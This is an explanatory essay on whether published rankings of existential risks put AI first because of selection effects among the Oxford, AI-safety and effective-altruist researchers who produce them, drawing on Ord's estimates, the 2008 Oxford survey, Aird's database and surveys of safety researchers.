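# Do existential risk rankings put AI first because of who makes them?

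## What is a selection effect, and why would it matter for ranking risks?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a permanent dystopia. Researchers have tried to estimate how likely one is to result from various causes, including nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). Some give their own best guesses, while others use elicitation, which means asking people for probabilities by a set procedure. Ordering the causes from most to least likely produces a ranking of risks, and AI comes first in most published rankings.

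Most of the people who make these rankings belong to a few overlapping groups of researchers with links to Oxford, AI safety researchers, and effective altruists. If people in these groups fear AI more than equally well-informed people elsewhere, AI could top the rankings because of who made them. This would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people who give estimates differ systematically from the people readers assume they represent.

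Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and a large part of it treats existential risk as a priority. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that the priority respondents give to AI risk has risen steadily since the survey first included it, while the priority they give to nuclear security and climate change rose until 2020 and then fell. The 2024 edition had roughly 1,850 respondents, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize*. These ratings measure priority rather than probability, so someone can favour work on AI because few other people do it, without thinking AI is the most likely cause of disaster.

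### Toby Ord's table

Toby Ord published one of the most comprehensive rankings in his book *The Precipice* (2020). 80,000 Hours, in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, introduced him as an Oxford academic and one of its own advisers; 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation within effective altruism. His table covers existential catastrophe over the next 100 years, and these are its main rows:

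| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks (such as nanotechnology) | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

Ord asked readers to take only the order of magnitude seriously, and wrote that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Michael Aird, a researcher who collects such estimates, found even that too precise in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020). He suspected that the estimates may remain uncertain by orders of magnitude even after years of study. He also could not tell whether "unaligned AI" covers only systems that seize control for their own ends, or also deliberate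 misuse of AI and a slow handover of power to machines. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new numbers, but he judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes in AI and pandemic risk were mixed. He thought none of the four had moved far.

Other estimates often measure something narrower. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had specialists and superforecasters spend months forecasting and debating. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000, according to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. Ord's category is broader than extinction and his period runs to 2120 instead of 2100, so his figures can't be compared directly with the tournament's. *The Returns to Science in the Presence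 of Technological Risk* (2023) describes superforecasters as generalists who have done well in short-term forecasting tournaments. It is unknown whether that skill carries over to questions about the year 2100.

### Why it matters who makes the estimates

The case for suspecting a selection effect starts with the lack of data. Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can count past cases. We have more evidence about natural hazards, because our species has survived them for some 2,000 centuries, which suggests that the risk per century is low. The record for nuclear weapons is less than a century long, and the AI systems that worry Ord are more capable than any that existed when he wrote.

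Even plentiful data on smaller disasters is a limited guide to extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives the example of terrorism. Researchers compiled over 13,000 attacks across 50 years and found that attacks get rarer at a steady rate as the death toll rises. Extending that trend to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack over the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The pattern holds over about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation needs it to hold for another seven. If the trend curved slightly downward, the estimate would be at least a thousand times smaller. Estimates of AI risk have no comparable trend to extend.

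So the numbers depend on judgement, and it will be a long time before anyone can check that judgement against events. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy is slow in this field and that there are few good short-run proxies for the outcomes that matter. A weather forecaster who overstates the chance of rain finds out within the week, but someone who puts AI catastrophe at 1 in 10 by 2120 will not live to see the outcome.

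Aird, in *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), observed that the people who make these estimates are typically those most worried about existential risk, and are therefore arguably "selected for" above-average pessimism. He also noted other reasons for doubt, including that some estimates are little more than quick guesses. He collected them anyway because he thought they were likely to be better than nothing, and perhaps much better. He also worried that readers would fix on Ord's figures because so few others existed. If later estimators also fix on those figures, ten rankings from one circle represent considerably fewer than ten independent opinions.

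Selection puts AI too high in a ranking only if whatever brought the judges into the field also raises their estimate of the risk from AI, and raises it more than their estimates of the other risks. This second condition is the hardest part of the argument to establish.

The answer matters because major conclusions depend on the size of the risk estimates. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concedes that a 10% chance over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, but argues that no available forecast is reliable enough to establish such a number. James Fodor's *Critical Review of The Precipice* points to Ord's central thesis that humanity is passing through a short period of uniquely high risk. That thesis depends on estimates roughly as large as Ord's.

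### Where selection can act

Entry selection happens when people choose or leave a field of work. An invented example shows how strong it can be. Suppose 1,000 people read the arguments about AI, and 300 conclude that the risk is 10% while 700 conclude that it is 0.1%. If one in ten of the first group and one in a hundred of the second take up AI safety as a career, the field gains 30 people from the first group and 7 from the second. A survey of those 37 would find a median estimate of 10%, compared with 0.1% among all 1,000 readers. This hundredfold difference would arise even if everyone reasoned carefully and answered honestly.

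A reader commenting on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compared estimates from AI safety circles to a survey of philosophers of religion. Most of those specialists are theists, but it would be a mistake to infer that most philosophers are. A similar selection effect may have influenced the survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett of people who work in AI safety and governance. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that their median estimate for an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, higher than in earlier surveys of AI experts in general, and attributes the difference to respondents having been worried enough about AI to make a career of it. The respondents still disagreed widely, with individual answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%.

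Even when a survey invites a representative sample of a profession, its results can be skewed if the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. This is called non-response bias. Critics have raised this concern about the largest poll of AI researchers to date, which had 2,778 respondents, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes some researchers who think the results lean towards alarm. AI Impacts, which ran the poll, says in its *FAQ* that 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey, which means few sceptics could have quit partway through. But the completion rate doesn't show whether people who ignored the invitation held different views.

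A ranking can include only the risks that researchers ask about. The tournament results that Hadshar tabulates include AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural hazards, but not climate change. The organisers also kept engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because their funders feared that public discussion might spread dangerous ideas. They asked those questions in a shorter survey afterwards.

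The choice of definition works in a similar way. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that one school dominates the study of existential risk, and that it defines such risk by the loss of very large quantities of future value, on ethical assumptions that most people do not share. Under a definition based on lost potential, a future in which everyone survives but machines hold power permanently can count as an existential catastrophe, while a nuclear war that kills billions does not if it is followed by a full recovery within a few centuries. Ranking risks by expected deaths this century might produce quite a different order, even if forecasters' beliefs about what will happen stayed the same.

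### A bias on every risk, and a bias on AI alone

A ranking depends on comparisons between numbers, and some errors drop out of a comparison. Write $p$ for the figure that an unselected but equally informed group would give for a risk, and $b$ for the factor by which selection multiplies it. AI then ranks above nuclear war whenever

$$b_{AI} \times p_{AI} > b_{nuclear} \times p_{nuclear}$$

If the two bias factors are equal they cancel, and the order is what it would have been without any bias.

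If existential risk research attracts pessimists who overestimate every danger tenfold, correcting for their bias doesn't change the ranking. Dividing Ord's figures by ten gives AI 1 in 100, engineered pandemics 1 in 300, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 10,000 each. But if the same people overestimate only AI tenfold, the correction lowers AI to 1 in 100, which is below engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, though still ten times above nuclear war. General pessimism therefore matters for how much society should spend on existential risk as a whole, but only a bias that inflates AI more than the other risks matters for whether AI should rank first.

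Very large distortions can be of the general kind. titotal quotes an experiment in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about extinction by 2100. Asked for percentages, they gave medians of 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Asked to fill in "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events such as death by lightning, the same pool of people gave 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million. At least one pair of answers must be wildly wrong. But the change of format cut the total by a factor of about 750,000 and the AI figure by about 600,000, so AI's size relative to the total barely moved. (The comparison leaves out nuclear war and pandemics, so it cannot show that the whole order would survive.)

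Real groups can differ in both ways at once. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the 2022 tournament, found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. That extra gap on AI could affect the order of the risks, but it does not show which group is wrong.

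titotal suggests that people may overstate the importance of their own field, since AI safety researchers might prefer to think that they are saving humanity and not just solving technical software problems. Nuclear analysts and virologists presumably have some of the same bias. If the bias is equally strong in every field, it would roughly cancel in an own-field comparison, where specialists estimate only the risk they work on. In a within-group comparison, where the same people estimate every risk, it would cancel only if the group draws evenly on the different fields. A group made up mostly of AI researchers would inflate the estimate for AI but not the others.

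Another selection effect would occur even if the panel of estimators were perfectly representative. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high* (2026), a blog post without peer review, applies the "optimizer's curse" to risk rankings: the risk ranked first in a list of noisy estimates has probably been overestimated. In its worked example, threat A has a true probability of 0.25% but an estimate of 2%, so it wrongly ranks above threat B, which has a true probability of 1% and an estimate of 1.1%. Poorly understood risks are the most likely to be ranked too high, because estimates of them have larger errors, and AI is much less well understood than asteroids. The headline factor of 50,000 comes from a simulation with 100 threats and typical errors of two orders of magnitude, and according to the post, it could be orders of magnitude off. The optimizer's curse itself does not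 depend on that simulation.

### What the origin of an estimate can show

Selection can change how much an estimate counts as evidence, but it doesn't show that the estimate is false. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to treat a belief's origin as proof that it is false. A person who went into AI safety because AI frightened them may have been right to be frightened, and most cancer researchers presumably thought cancer was serious before they started. But if only people with high estimates join AI safety, the field's median will be high whether the risk is high or low, so an outsider learns little from it. An outsider learns a good deal more if people arrive undecided and raise their estimates as they study.

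The invented example of 1,000 readers shows how hard it is to tell these situations apart. With the same headcounts as before, the 300 worried readers could be the ones who followed the technical arguments most closely. Entry selection would then have picked out the better judges, and the wider group's median of 0.1% would be the misleading number.

Some pressures also push estimates down. titotal mentions normalcy bias, the tendency to expect the future to resemble the present, and the ostrich effect, in which people avoid information that would distress them. An academic may also give a lower figure to avoid sounding eccentric. Belonging to the community does not determine a person's estimate. Hadshar lists an estimate of 0.0005% by 2120 from Fodor, whose critique of Ord appeared on the effective altruists' forum. That is 20,000 times lower than Ord's estimate.

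Selection also affects the groups that might serve as a neutral check. A talented generalist forecaster who comes to believe that AI is very dangerous has a strong reason to quit general forecasting and work on AI. The forecasters who remain will then tend to be less worried, so their low median estimate of AI risk is open to the same doubt as the high median among AI safety researchers.

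## Who has produced the rankings that put AI first?

The worry about selection effects depends on the assumption that the rankings come from a few connected groups. Two public collections of estimates support this assumption fairly well. But there are very few rankings to check, and AI's lead in some of them is weaker than their reputation suggests.

### The 2008 Oxford survey

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, hosted a conference on global catastrophic risks. The organisers passed an informal questionnaire around the participants, asking for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers:

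| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
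| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI ties for first in this table with weapons made by molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom. All wars combined come just behind. AI's high place also depends on the question being about extinction. For disasters that kill at least a million people, it ranks seventh of the eight causes. The AI figure only halves between a million deaths and extinction, while the figure for nuclear war falls by a factor of 30. The typical respondent apparently thought that superintelligent AI would either do fairly little harm or kill everybody.

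The questionnaire did not list climate change, so climate change could not outrank AI. Respondents could write in other risks, and several added climate-induced disasters.

The Oxford Martin School's event page, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), describes scholars from many disciplines and topics ranging from nuclear terrorism to supernovae. The speakers included nuclear policy analysts, astronomers, a virologist and a particle physicist. Only one of about twenty talks dealt mainly with AI, and the speaker was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety research. If the respondents resembled the speakers, most of them had no professional stake in AI.

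The respondents may not have resembled the speakers, though. Sandberg and Bostrom don't say how many people answered or what fields they came from. Aird notes in *Database of existential risk estimates* that a later review by Cambridge researchers gives the number as only 13. With 13 answers, the median is the seventh-highest, so replacing two or three respondents could have broken the tie in either direction.

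Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution, citing the availability heuristic (judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind) and unpacking bias (giving an event more probability once someone has split it into parts). They also noted that they had left out blank answers, some of which might have meant "zero". Their warning doesn't cover who attends a conference on catastrophes.

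That omission could matter more for AI than for other risks. Suppose 13 people returned the form and four left the AI question blank because they thought superintelligent AI was impossible. The published median would be the fifth-lowest of the nine answers. Counting the four blanks as zeros would lower it to the third-lowest of those nine. Few people would think a natural pandemic was impossible, so dropping blanks could inflate the AI median without inflating the pandemic one. The report doesn't give the number of blanks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

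### Counting the side-by-side estimates

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. This literature review became the database of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. According to CSER, Aird then built a spreadsheet combining the studies from that review with estimates he had found elsewhere. The two collections therefore overlap, so finding the same number in both doesn't confirm it.

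The version of the spreadsheet that Aird (2020) last updated on 20 May of that year gives nine unconditional estimates of existential catastrophe from AI. Five of them cover AI alone: a survey of machine learning researchers, and individual guesses by Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Stuart Armstrong. These run from about 5% to 50%, but none of them can rank AI against anything else. The other four come from sources that also estimate at least one other cause. Three more sources estimate two or more causes and leave AI out, which makes seven side-by-side sources in total:

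| Source | Affiliation | Year | Method | Top-ranked risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference survey | Future of Humanity Institute (organiser) | 2008 | Informal questionnaire | AI and nanotech weapons, tied |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | Global Challenges Foundation; Future of Humanity Institute | 2015 | Literature review, workshops and personal judgement | AI, unless the true figure is near the bottom of its range |
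| Ord | Future of Humanity Institute | 2020 | Personal judgement | AI |
| Fodor | Writer on the effective altruists' forum | 2020 | Personal judgement, in reply to Ord | AI (of two risks) |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Future of Humanity Institute | 2017 | Extrapolation and simple models | Unclear; covers only pandemics and biological attack |
| Denkenberger | ALLFED | 2018 | Model with a small survey as input | Nuclear war; AI not included |
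| Sandberg | Future of Humanity Institute | 2018 | Denkenberger's model with changed inputs | Nuclear war; AI not included |

The sources don't all measure the same thing. The 2008 survey covered extinction. Pamlin and Armstrong estimated the chance that civilisation collapses without recovering or that all human life ends. Denkenberger estimated the share of humanity's future potential that nuclear war puts at risk each year.

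All three wide-ranging tables that include AI involve staff of a single Oxford institute. Sandberg and Ord also gave a joint talk with a colleague at the 2008 conference. The fourth source, Fodor's reply to Ord, covers only AI and engineered pandemics. So the suspicion about authorship is correct for this set, and "a few connected communities" is, if anything, too broad a description.

A reader who counts entries instead of authors will greatly overestimate how many people have independently compared these risks, because one source can appear many times. In the spreadsheet, the 2008 questionnaire takes up nine rows and Ord's estimates take up eighteen. The Cambridge review lists the questionnaire under five separate source numbers.

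The way the compilers searched may explain some of this concentration. Aird gathered the estimates he knew of and asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to send him more, so he could easily have missed a ranking in an insurance or defence journal. Beard and colleagues searched more widely, and many of their sources come from outside the field. But the outsiders they describe were mostly modelling one hazard, such as influenza, asteroids or climate, and had no reason to compare it with AI. Outside rankings may be scarce partly because people outside the field have little interest in ranking these risks.

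The wider field is also concentrated. The only recent books that the academic review *Extinction of the human species* picks out are *The Precipice* and edited volumes from Beard and colleagues in Cambridge.

### Where AI does not clearly come first

Pamlin and Armstrong's report gives AI a range of 0–10%, according to Aird's spreadsheet. The next-highest figure is 0.5%, for both ecological catastrophe and a catch-all category of uncertain risks. The middle of the AI range is ten times that, but the bottom would put AI last. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation outside effective altruism, published the report, and only one of the two authors came from the Oxford group.

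Denkenberger's estimate is a more striking exception. ALLFED, the organisation he leads, researches how to feed people after disasters such as a nuclear winter. His model puts the loss of humanity's future potential from full-scale nuclear war at about 0.29% per year. If that rate stayed constant, the loss over a century would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0029)^{100} \approx 25\%$$

which is well above Ord's 10% for AI. Sandberg changed some of the inputs and got 0.051% per year, or about 5% over a century. That is half of Ord's figure for AI but 50 times his figure for nuclear war. These comparisons are loose, because a 25% expected loss of potential could come from a higher chance of a partial loss.

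The evidence behind Denkenberger's number is thin. He took the probability of war from an earlier study and the estimate of damage from a survey he sent to 31 researchers, seven of whom replied, including himself. He also works on recovery from nuclear war, so anyone who discounts AI researchers' estimates of AI risk should discount his estimate too.

Writers for 80,000 Hours produced separate profiles of nuclear war and climate change in 2016. The table leaves these out because they had different authors. On Aird's reading, which he says may be mistaken, they imply a loss of future potential of 0.6–6% from nuclear war and 0.1–2% from extreme climate change. Ord's figure for each is 0.1%. So effective altruists haven't always given low estimates for risks other than AI. People in or near these communities have put the nuclear risk anywhere from 0.005% (Pamlin and Armstrong) to 25% (implied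 by Denkenberger), a 5,000-fold spread. The spreadsheet's estimates for AI run from 0.05% to 50%, excluding the zero at the bottom of Pamlin and Armstrong's range. That is a 1,000-fold spread, so belonging to the group doesn't determine what someone thinks about either risk.

Fodor argued that Ord's estimates were much too high, but he still rated AI as about 250 times more dangerous than engineered pandemics, at 0.05% against 0.0002%. The ratio is rough because he estimated existential risk for AI but extinction for pandemics, and considered only one path to an AI catastrophe. He published the numbers mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord, and asked readers not to take them very seriously.

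Fodor's AI estimate also shows how errors can enter these collections. Aird's spreadsheet gives it as 0.05%, but Hadshar's later list gives it as 0.0005%. Somebody probably copied the probability as a decimal, 0.0005, and added a percent sign without converting it. If Aird's figure is right, Fodor's estimate is 200 times lower than Ord's, not 20,000 times.

### The methods behind the numbers

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods of estimating existential risk on four criteria: rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. They called the assessment informal. These are their ratings for the methods that matter most here:

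| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | Low/Medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Structured elicitation | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

About 45% of the sources in the review relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. For pandemics, climate and asteroids, researchers have adapted large scientific models, the highest-rated method. A table that lists AI alongside these risks may therefore be comparing an opinion with the output of a model.

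The estimates for other risks aren't always better. Many estimates for nuclear war, volcanoes and pandemics come from simple extrapolation, which Beard and colleagues rate as less rigorous than a survey. They cite two assessments of the risk that influenza research could start a pandemic, which used the same simple model but produced results more than seven orders of magnitude apart. They also found that existential risk researchers often cite one estimate of the frequency of supervolcanic eruptions that many volcanologists consider pessimistic. This is a single example, but it suggests that researchers in the field favor high estimates for other risks as well as AI.

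A ranking can tolerate larger errors in its numbers than a cost-benefit analysis can. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that policymakers who only need to set priorities may be satisfied with knowing which catastrophe is more probable. If AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, as Ord's table implies, each figure could be wrong by a factor of five and AI would still come first. But errors as large as those in the influenza example would exceed even a hundredfold gap.

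Beard and colleagues wanted the field to use structured expert elicitation more, especially on AI, because unstructured surveys were so common there. In the best-known version, the Delphi technique, a panel of experts answers a set of questions, and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. People with extreme answers have to justify them. The panel then answers again, for two or more rounds. A newer version called IDEA lets the experts argue directly and then collects their final estimates anonymously, without pushing them to agree.

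These procedures make people explain their views, which can change what they say. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, asked infectious disease experts whether a natural disease could kill a billion people. At first they tended to reject the idea. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what properties such a disease would need. By the end only one still called it impossible, citing confidence in the public health response. The experts still refused to let him quote them because they feared for their reputations. A plain survey might have recorded their first reaction as an expert estimate of zero, so low estimates from outside specialists need as much scrutiny as high estimates from insiders.

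Beard and colleagues acknowledge that even with structured elicitation, whoever picks the experts can bias the result. A Delphi panel of ten AI safety researchers would give more insight into its reasoning than a show of hands at a conference, but all its members would still come from one field. The 2022 tournament partly addressed this problem by recruiting from several fields.

### How independent are the estimates?

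Averaging many guesses works when their errors are independent, because the errors then tend to cancel. Beard and colleagues doubt that this holds in existential risk research. People often fill in surveys at conferences, where they can influence one another, and even an anonymous online survey may not produce independent judgements in such a close-knit community. Aird gives a similar warning on the spreadsheet's current front page, saying the estimates are "unlikely to be very independent" because many of the estimators had seen each other's numbers or talked at length.

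A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If $n$ estimates are equally noisy and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, their average is as precise as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. For the four sources that rate AI beside another cause, an assumed correlation of 0.6 would give 4 / 2.8, or about 1.4. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and the four sources don't even ask the same question, so this is only an illustration.

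*Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, lists three sources for the risk of human extinction, but they rest on one survey and one modelling assumption. The poster had been telling people that the chance of extinction within about a century was around 10%, or between 5% and 19%. The first source was the 2008 survey. The second was a 2018 Vox article that cites the same survey and gives a range with an upper end of 19%, the survey's overall median. The third was the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, which assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% per year in its modelling. Aird left that number out of his database because it was never meant as an estimate.

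Ord's figure for AI also draws on other people's views. He explained it as a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that we then fail to stay in charge of our future. He defended the 20% partly by pointing out that the people working on AI alignment find it extremely difficult and aren't very hopeful. Relying on those researchers makes sense if they understand the problem best. But if AI safety selects for pessimists, their pessimism raises Ord's estimate for AI and not his estimate for nuclear war.

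Some estimators have tried to keep their own view separate from other people's, as Shah did when he described his 5% as his opinion before taking those views into account. Others put little weight on their numbers. Christiano said of his estimate, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

The later rankings aren't simply copies of the first. Nanotech weapons tied with AI in 2008, but in 2015 Pamlin and Armstrong put nanotechnology at 0.01%, and Ord's 2% for "other" human-made risks covers nanotechnology along with much else. If later authors had only anchored on the 2008 medians, nanotechnology would have stayed near the top. A critic could say that the topic went out of fashion within a small group, but I find it at least as plausible that the estimators were responding to AI advancing quickly after 2008 while molecular manufacturing didn't.

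Shared funding could also link estimates, but these sources document few such ties. Beard and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, commissioned superforecasters to estimate the chance of nuclear war. Open Philanthropy also supported Manheim's work on infectious disease. Neither project was about AI. Aird built his database for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk. None of this shows that a funder influenced AI's place in a ranking.

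The rankings may also influence who makes the next ones. Aird believes the 2008 survey contributed to his career change, and he expected that most readers of his post had seen its numbers too. If a high figure for AI leads worried readers to join the field, later estimates will come from people the earlier ones helped recruit.

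## Does existential risk work attract people who already fear AI?

The surveys below measure what AI safety researchers believe now, not what they believed before they joined the field, so nobody can say directly how much of their concern they already had when they joined. Indirect evidence suggests that people already worried about AI are more likely to join, but it gives little idea of how much more likely.

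### How unworried people drop out of the estimates

Aird explained in a forum discussion why he expects existential risk estimates to come from unusually worried people. People outside the field rarely publish an estimate, because they don't care enough about the question to work one out. If they did publish one, readers would tend to ignore them for having no record on the subject, which they never built because they didn't think the risk was high. Aird said readers are therefore "effectively selecting who to listen to" partly by what those people's estimates would be.

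Aird was answering a commenter who took people seriously only once they had shown they could reason about weird futures, and who knew of no such person who put the risk below 10%. Aird named several, including the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, whose estimate for this century was 0–1%. He also pointed out that he has never shown he can reason well about tax policy, because he thinks the long-term future matters more. Someone who thought tax policy was overwhelmingly important would be wrong to conclude that he couldn't do it. In the same way, a very good thinker who decided that AI risk was small might never write about it. Aird didn't think this called for a massive correction, and he still gave specialists more weight than other people.

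Employers can also filter for people who worry about AI. In *casebash's Shortform*, the forum user casebash objected to people less worried about AI joining a forecasting organisation and then using what they learned there to profit from the AI boom. He wanted such organisations to hire more carefully to protect trust within the community, not to change anyone's forecasts. But an organisation that followed his advice would employ fewer unworried forecasters, so its average estimate of AI risk would probably rise even if nobody changed their mind.

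Some people who worry about AI end up in a different field. titotal points out that people who care about AI's present-day harms and don't expect human-level AI soon often call themselves AI ethicists. They may know a great deal about AI, but they are unlikely to attend a meeting on existential risk and fill in its questionnaire.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) examines how the field recruits people and holds together. It describes how overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety merged into one community, and traces that community through four activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who wants to think about the ethics of her subject. She joins a student group,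 reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI), follows the forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models.

This student starts out concerned about technology in general and comes to fear extinction later, through her reading and the people around her. So even this fairly critical account of the field doesn't explain its members' fears entirely by who chooses to join. Ahmed and her colleagues were studying a culture, and they didn't measure anyone's probability estimates before or after joining.

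These filters affect the ranking only if they raise AI's figure more than the others, and there is good reason to expect that they do. People who fear nuclear war above all can work in arms control, which existed long before effective altruism, but people who fear that AI will kill everyone have had far fewer places to work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential AI risk left academia's intellectual ecosystem and built their own. If the most worried nuclear specialists mostly work elsewhere while the most worried AI specialists work inside the community that makes the rankings, the community's median for AI will be too high relative to its median for nuclear war.

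### Selection among arguments

A newcomer with no prior fear of AI could still get a lopsided picture from reading. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argued in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing convincing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community has put comparable effort into finding arguments against this view. He quoted a discussion among Samotsvety members, one of whom compared the situation to Christian apologetics. Full-time apologists far outnumber their full-time opponents, so a fair-minded person who reads the debate will find that believers have an answer to everything. The same forecaster added that defenders of evolution had similar resources against creationists, so a lopsided debate doesn't show that the dominant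 side is wrong.

Someone whose first reaction is that AI has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction will work in another field. Their objections would probably be weak if you asked for them, and AI safety researchers would have good answers ready. Those objections might become much stronger after years of work, but nobody has any reason to do that work, so the best sceptical case may never have been written down.

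Sempere saw a related problem in everyday debate. Some advocates remark that newcomers each have their own reason for rejecting the advocates' theory, and can be persuaded one by one. He thought a fair procedure would weigh all the objections together. Ten objections might each look weaker than the case for danger but outweigh it when combined.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest and most pessimistic AI safety organisations, replied that selection effects of this sort are trivial, because every widespread claim faces some selection unrelated to its truth. People presumably assert eleven-syllable sentences slightly more often than twelve-syllable ones, but we can still judge whether either kind is true. When both sides of a question have had advocates for decades, he argued, a reader may need a little longer to find the main arguments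 but can then judge them directly. He also thought an imbalance of effort matters less as a debate ages. Even if people put ten times as much work into finding reasons to worry, the imbalance makes less difference by the thousandth argument than by the tenth.

Bensinger weakened this reply by conceding that the effort spent arguing against AI risk was shallower. He thought people might have spent more effort arguing against it than for it, but of the sort that goes into winning an office argument or writing a newspaper column. Sempere's colleague claimed something similar. A reader who looks up the main arguments will find years of careful work arguing for AI risk and quick rebuttals against it, and reading more carefully won't supply objections that nobody has developed.

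Bensinger's advice is still right for anyone who can evaluate the arguments, since an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who went looking for it. It helps much less with a ranking. People consult a table of probabilities largely because they can't evaluate every argument about AI, pandemics and nuclear war themselves, and they rely on the estimators having heard the strongest arguments on both sides.

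Sempere, one of the strongest advocates of the selection argument, applied it to himself and still arrived at an estimate that would put AI at the top of Toby Ord's table. He objected to estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, and after all his discounts he put his own figure at around 10%. Ord's estimate for AI over a century is also 10%. Sempere did say that his doubts left him marginally more concerned about other risks.

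Some readers already make this kind of correction. A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied to the essay that she finds the arguments of very worried researchers fairly persuasive, but lowers her estimate to about 5% because of worries like Sempere's. She noted that researchers who expect this discounting could be encouraged to give more extreme numbers. Another commenter doubted that anyone makes such a correction. He suspected that 5% had become a polite way of saying "can't rule it out", and asked why so few people choose 0.1%.

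### Surveys that sample the worried on purpose

Three surveys have collected probability estimates from people in AI safety and existential risk. Respondents were invited because they work in these areas, so the medians describe the field and can't be used to represent a wider group of experts.

| Survey | Invited | Answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, August 2020 | 135 | 75 (56%) | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
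| Bensinger, May 2021 | about 117 | 44 (38%) | Future drastically less valuable because AI systems don't do what their deployers want | 30% | 40% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Summit attendees | 59 who agreed to publication | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett approached the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, Open Philanthropy, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, several university groups and some independent researchers. Their respondents put the risk at a median of 5% over the next 50 years. Astral Codex Ten reports that the all-time figure rose from 10% to 25% when respondents imagined a world without a directed effort to prevent catastrophe.

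Bensinger sent his questions to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and a Berkeley research centre passed the questions on to colleagues. No respondent listed DeepMind as an affiliation.

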